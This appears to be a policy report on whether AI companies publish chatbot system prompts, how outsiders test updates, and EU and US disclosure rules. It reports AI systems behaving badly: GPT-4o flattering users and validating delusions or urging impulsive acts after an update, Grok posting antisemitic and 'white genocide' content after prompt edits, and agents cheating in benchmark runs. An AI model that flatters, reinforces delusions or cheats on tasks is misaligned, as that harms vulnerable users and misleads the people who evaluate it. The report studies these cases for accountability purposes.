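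Reruns are a less reliable guide to what happened in the app. Without Claude's unpublished tool instructions, a tester can't reproduce how Claude decides to search the web, or find out whether one of those instructions strengthens or cancels a new line in the core prompt. Anthropic also uses unpublished versions of the core prompt in many chats, so a comparison of two published versions may apply to only some users. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts, so outsiders can't run a before-and-after comparison using official texts.

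The method also can't find a cause in the model's weights. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompts in April 2025, a tester could have run the old and new prompts on one API model and found little difference, while the retrained model kept flattering people in the app. When a company changes the model and the prompt together, a tester can separate the two effects by running both prompts on both models, but only while the API still offers the old model.

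Even without the old model, a rerun could help show whether deleting the rules about emotional dependence affects how Claude Fable 5.1 behaves. A tester could run the model with its published prompt, then with the deleted rules added, and compare how often it encourages lonely users to keep talking. If the rules made no difference, that would support the theory that Anthropic had trained the restraint into the model.

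### Why are the apps harder to test?

Results from the API may not apply to the apps that most people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through API endpoints that OpenAI offers for evaluating ChatGPT's models. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app than through the API, but the difference was smaller.

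The researchers also compared their API results with an earlier run of the same 14 scenarios. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October it showed more good behaviour than bad, although the endpoint's name was the same. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are less likely to explain the shift. The test may have detected OpenAI's October 3 update on users in distress, if that update had reached the API by then.

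For the app tests, the assistants copied each message by hand and collected 560 replies in 28 conversations. The comparison of 70% with 67% needs 7,500 replies, which would take 125 hours at one minute each. A script would be faster, but companies can block accounts that seem automated. Sending so many messages could also push an account over its usage limit, after which ChatGPT may switch to a different model and spoil the comparison.

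When a chatbot has memory, earlier test questions can influence later answers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using new accounts and temporary chats, but that prevented them from testing their suspicion that memory makes chatbots reinforce delusions. Routing is also hard to control, because a tester may choose one model and have a different one answer an emotional message. The researchers point out that nobody can test ChatGPT's router at scale through the API.

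A tester may miss an experiment on a small share of users. If OpenAI gives an update to a random 5% of accounts, 20 test accounts have only a 64% chance of including at least one that receives it. Reaching 95% takes about 60 accounts. People who compare notes online can make the opposite mistake and think that ChatGPT has changed for everyone when OpenAI is running two versions at the same time.

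### Does Gray Swan's tracker follow updates?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, publicly records how models behave on safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for sycophancy, and 78 model reports. It mainly compares models and doesn't track updates to a single one. Gray Swan tests each new release and publishes one report per model, so an update that keeps the model's name, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025, could be released and withdrawn without a new report.

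Testing can reveal large differences. The cheating benchmark in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs. That is enough to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. But detecting an increase from 8% to 11% after an update would take about 1,500 independent runs per version.

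Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents other outsiders from repeating the tests after an update. Gray Swan could itself run the sycophancy benchmark every month on the models behind the main chatbots, with the same settings each time.

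## Do companies publish for reputation, or because rules require it?

Anthropic and xAI chose to publish their chatbots' prompts, probably in large part to help their reputations. Europe's code of practice for AI models calls for companies to give their system prompts to a regulator, which keeps them confidential. In the United States, federal agencies may ask to see the prompts of products they buy, but this doesn't make the prompts public either.

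### The case that companies publish to look good

The timing of companies' promises suggests that they are protecting their reputations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025. xAI then announced the GitHub repository, stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring together, and said it hoped they would "strengthen your trust in Grok". Platformer welcomed the repository "if the company sticks with it", and noted that xAI had just missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. OpenAI made its main promises a week after its flattering update reached users. A promise is easy to make at such a moment, and it gives journalists something else to report.

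Babuschkin's earlier defence of open prompts also came during a scandal. He began the post, which Willison reproduced, by telling critics that they were making too much of one employee's unapproved edit.

Anthropic published its system prompts in August 2024 without a scandal to respond to. Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection firm Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic seemed to want to look more open than OpenAI and Google. He thought the company had weighed the added risk against the publicity and the chance to appear "more virtuous than their competitors".

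A company that publishes voluntarily decides how much to publish and can later publish less. Anthropic now acknowledges that many chats use prompt versions it keeps private, xAI let its repository fall out of date, and OpenAI stopped listing known limitations when it updated models. None of these promises carried a penalty for breaking it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports retreats from weightier pledges too, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

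Partial publication also gives companies an incentive to put embarrassing instructions where outsiders can't read them. If a company's published prompt tells its chatbot to steer away from a subject the company finds awkward, a journalist will probably notice. The company can get much the same effect from a tool description, a reminder inserted during the chat or a round of training, none of which journalists can read. The incentive grows as people read the published prompt more closely. There is no evidence that Anthropic or xAI has moved text for this reason. Anthropic apparently moved its rules for ending abusive chats out of the published prompt, but it had nothing obvious to hide.

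### How a public record can still hurt the company that publishes it

Even if a company publishes only to improve its reputation, it gives critics a text to compare with other evidence. Willison needed xAI's published prompt history to show that it did not contain the line xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts. Nobody can catch OpenAI in a similar discrepancy, because it has never published ChatGPT's prompt. A company that publishes carelessly therefore risks more embarrassment of this kind than one that publishes nothing.

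Publication might also deter bad edits. An employee who wants to add a political instruction may hesitate if colleagues and reporters will see the change, and a careless one may check the wording more closely. But publication wouldn't deter a rogue employee if the company updates the public repository by hand and the edit never reaches it. Nor did it prevent a deliberate edit in July 2025, when xAI added its line about "politically incorrect" claims to a public file that journalists were already watching. However, nobody can count the edits that staff decided not to make.

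There is better evidence that companies' own words can be used against them. In December 2025, a group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and ten other companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot answers. They warned, citing OpenAI's postmortem of the GPT-4o update, that rewarding a model for users' thumbs-up ratings can make it sycophantic. They also copied the postmortem's list of harms into their definition of sycophancy, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had published the postmortem to restore confidence in ChatGPT, and seven months later officials were using it as evidence that developers knew of the danger. Jess Asato's lawyers have used Grok's public instructions against xAI in a similar way.

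These cases suggest that companies disclose for more than public relations, because a company interested only in its image would have admitted less. They also give companies a reason to admit less next time. The attorneys general sent the same letter to thirteen companies, but they took much of their account of how training causes flattery from what OpenAI had openly admitted.

### Does publishing prompts separate careful companies from careless ones?

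Economists have a standard way to think about this. An action tells the public something about a company's hidden qualities only if it costs companies without those qualities more. For prompt publication to work as such a signal, the gain in reputation has to be larger than a careful company's cost and smaller than a careless company's:

cost to a careful company < gain in reputation < cost to a careless company

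Suppose a company gains 10 points in reputation by publishing, loses 1 to the work involved, and loses 40 if the public sees an embarrassing line. A careful company has a 5% chance of publishing such a line, and a careless one has a 50% chance. The careful company expects to lose 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it publishes. The careless company expects to lose 1 + 0.50 × 40 = 21, so it does not, and the public can tell the two apart by whether they publish.

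Now suppose the careless company can keep nine out of ten embarrassing lines in unpublished text. Its chance of exposure falls to 5% and its expected cost to 3. Both companies then publish, so the public can't tell from publication which one is careless. The numbers are invented, but this second case is closer to how prompt publication works today, because companies choose which text to release and nobody outside can compare it with what the model receives.

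The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough test. Seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Credited with publishing prompts? | Overall grade | Information-sharing grade | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | No | C | B- | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | No | C | B- | Signed |
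| Meta | No | D+ | D+ | Declined |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D | No public position |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | Signed |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | No public position |
| Mistral | No | F | D- | Signed |

Of the two companies that publish prompts, one got the highest grade and the other, xAI, was one of three that failed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came second and third without publishing theirs. The overall grades cover subjects far from system prompts, such as military use and whistleblowing, so they don't measure how carefully a company edits its chatbot. Still, anyone who took xAI's published prompts as a sign that it was a responsible company would have been badly wrong.

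Companies that publish their prompts aren't consistently more open in general, either. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, xAI and OpenAI both got no points for basic information about their models, such as the kinds of input they accept. Anthropic came second overall among the six companies included in all three editions since 2023.

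Continuing to publish for years may be a better signal than starting. Any company can post a few files after a scandal, but keeping them current means updating them with every release, including the awkward ones. Anthropic was still adding prompts in November 2026, more than two years after it started, while xAI's repository had stalled about a year after the first of its scandals. However, Anthropic's archive takes less effort to maintain because it leaves so much out. Automatically publishing everything the model receives, apart from users' private data, would be a much stronger signal, as would letting an independent inspector compare the public text with the running one. Either would be very difficult for a company that relied on hidden instructions.

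### Checking the companies' claims

Incomplete publication doesn't hurt a company's reputation if the people who grade it don't notice the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index covered eight companies and credited only Anthropic and xAI on its indicator for system prompts. It described xAI's repository as the prompt text "used across its Grok product suite", although Willison had shown in July that the repository was incomplete. The institute also dated Grok's first prompt scandal to February 2024, a year too early.

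In the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute corrected the date, added Mistral and again credited only Anthropic and xAI. It noted that xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025, but still wrote that the company "regularly releases" its prompts. It was assessing Grok 4.1, but the institute's list of the repository's contents has prompts for Grok 4 and Grok 3 and none labelled 4.1. Grok 4.1 may have used the Grok 4 file, but the institute didn't say whether it did. The July index was still the newest edition listed on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

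The institute was more careful about Anthropic, noting that the company's published prompts still lacked the descriptions of Claude's tools. It couldn't have considered Anthropic's notice about unpublished prompt versions, which appeared after the evidence had been collected.

The institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping a history of them and explaining the main design decisions. Neither Anthropic nor xAI does all of this. Anthropic seldom explains its changes, and xAI explained its July 2025 fixes but let its history lapse. Prompts are one of ten indicators behind the index's information-sharing grade and get no separate mark. xAI got a D in that category despite being credited for publishing its prompts, while OpenAI got a B- without that credit, so publishing prompts seems to have done little for xAI's standing with these experts.

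### Reasons for keeping prompts private

The most common objection to publishing prompts is that attackers can study the wording for weaknesses, although the specialists who spoke to ITPro in 2024 mostly considered the added danger small. One of them, Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, warned against exaggerating either the risks or the importance of the prompt.

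Users can also exploit a published rule without any technical skill. Claude Fable 5.1's prompt bans quoting song lyrics unless they were first published before 1929, so someone who has read it might try to pass off a newer song as an old one. This is a good reason to withhold the exact triggers of a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold a whole prompt, which is mostly about tone, formatting and product information.

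Competition may be a better reason to hide an unreleased feature than to hide the wording of a current chatbot's prompt. A company may worry that competitors will copy instructions it spent months refining, but they can already read extracted prompts in public collections, and Paterson's comments suggest that openness can be a selling point.

xAI's stated reason for not protecting its prompts was that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. If that is the principle, it applies just as much to the instructions for Grok's companion characters, which xAI left out of the repository, as to the ones it published.

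### What does Europe's code ask for?

In a 2024 open letter quoted by ITPro, current and former AI employees complained that companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments, "and none with civil society". Europe has since strengthened companies' obligations to governments, which include sharing system prompts.

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, including any that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Measure 7.1 of that chapter requires a company to describe how it intends a model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The company must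 also provide the system prompt.

All of this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the safety chapter, the office handles what it receives according to the AI Act's confidentiality rules (European Commission, 2025), so this measure does not give the public access to the prompt.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter includes Measure 7.1. xAI said it signed because it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews'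 *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The measure matters most for companies that publish nothing. OpenAI and Google have agreed to give European officials the system prompts that they don't show their users. Meta hasn't signed the code, but the Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply with the AI Act by other means, for example by comparing their practices with the code's.

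#### Which prompts, and what happens when they change?

The code calls for "the system prompt", although one model may run with many. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that a company must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including its website, phone apps and API. The AI Office has to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and a single prompt could mislead it. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when users tried to force a one-sided political answer, but its API prompt didn't. The AI Office may interpret the requirement differently than Chan does.

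The code defines a system prompt as text a model gets before the user's interaction begins. On a strict reading, that would exclude the reminders Anthropic inserts during a chat. Chan suggests the office could get such material through a different measure, which lets it request a detailed description of how a company has built the model into its products.

The rules are less clear about what a company must do when it edits a prompt. Companies submit the Model Report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the duty to update depends on risk, a company would have to report removing a rule against helping with biological weapons, but perhaps not adding an instruction to sound warmer. That distinction can fail. OpenAI, for example, considered the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update subtle until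 users began reporting the effects. Chan takes the stricter view that the office's copy must match the prompt in use, because the code defines the prompt as the text a model actually gets.

Chan suggests that the AI Office could check submissions by asking companies whether they are current, comparing them with prompts that users have extracted, or requesting records of how a company prevents unauthorized changes. The first method depends on the company's honesty, and the second on extracts that may be wrong. The third would have been useful after xAI's unauthorized edit of May 2025, mainly for establishing why the safeguard had failed.

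The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, examine models and order recalls. A company could therefore face much more serious consequences for an inaccurate Model Report than for an inaccurate GitHub repository, provided that officials look for the inaccuracies.

### What do American officials ask for?

President Trump's July 2025 order on AI bought by federal agencies, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows companies to disclose system prompts but doesn't require it. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, test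 results or other documents. The order treats model weights as more sensitive and says officials should avoid demanding them where practicable.

Under the exception for judgments that users can readily see, a company might argue that a slanted instruction is acceptable because it published the prompt. xAI would find it easier to defend its published instruction about politically incorrect claims this way than the unpublished instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

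The White House budget office set out the details in December 2025. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), it told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

System prompts are in a second, optional tier. An agency can ask for them if it needs more information about a particular use, and can also ask a reseller about any prompts the reseller has added. The answers go to the agency. If a vendor breaks the neutrality rules and won't correct the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. This is a real penalty, but it protects the government as a customer.

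In a footnote to its guidance, the Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components to a model under contract. Each agency can decide whether to require them, and the office didn't specifically mention edits to a prompt. The guidance exempts national security systems and will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) covered the new principles in a letter on acquisitions that May.

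Even a diligent federal agency might learn little about the chatbot that the public uses. When The New York Times tested Grok, a business version without the consumer prompts gave much more neutral answers. An agency could approve a version like that while people on X were getting quite different answers.

#### The attorneys general and sycophancy

The state attorneys general were more concerned with ordinary users. Forty-two of them signed the December 2025 letter, which asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Several of the letter's 16 requests go well beyond anything OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback. The attorneys general asked companies to keep a public log of incidents, publish safety results before each release, be ready to recall a chatbot whose harmful answers they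 can't stop, and directly notify users who may have received such answers. OpenAI announced its rollback publicly, but a person whom GPT-4o had encouraged to stop taking medication might never have seen the announcement.

When a company finds sycophantic or delusional answers, the Attorneys General want it to publicize the specific changes it makes to training data, fine-tuning and tests. That would cover the GPT-4o case, where the main causes were in training. None of the 16 requests mentions system prompts, so a company could meet them all without disclosing an edit like the ones that caused Grok's scandals.

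The letter isn't a law, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might already be breaking state laws, including those against deceptive practices. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The suit was modeled on an earlier consumer-protection case involving Meta and New Mexico (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

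Consumer law of this kind could in principle give voluntary disclosure some legal force. If a company tells the public that it publishes the prompts it runs but knowingly runs others, a state might argue that it deceived its customers. A cautious company could lower that risk by publishing accurately. It could also promise less or use looser wording, as OpenAI did about subtle updates.
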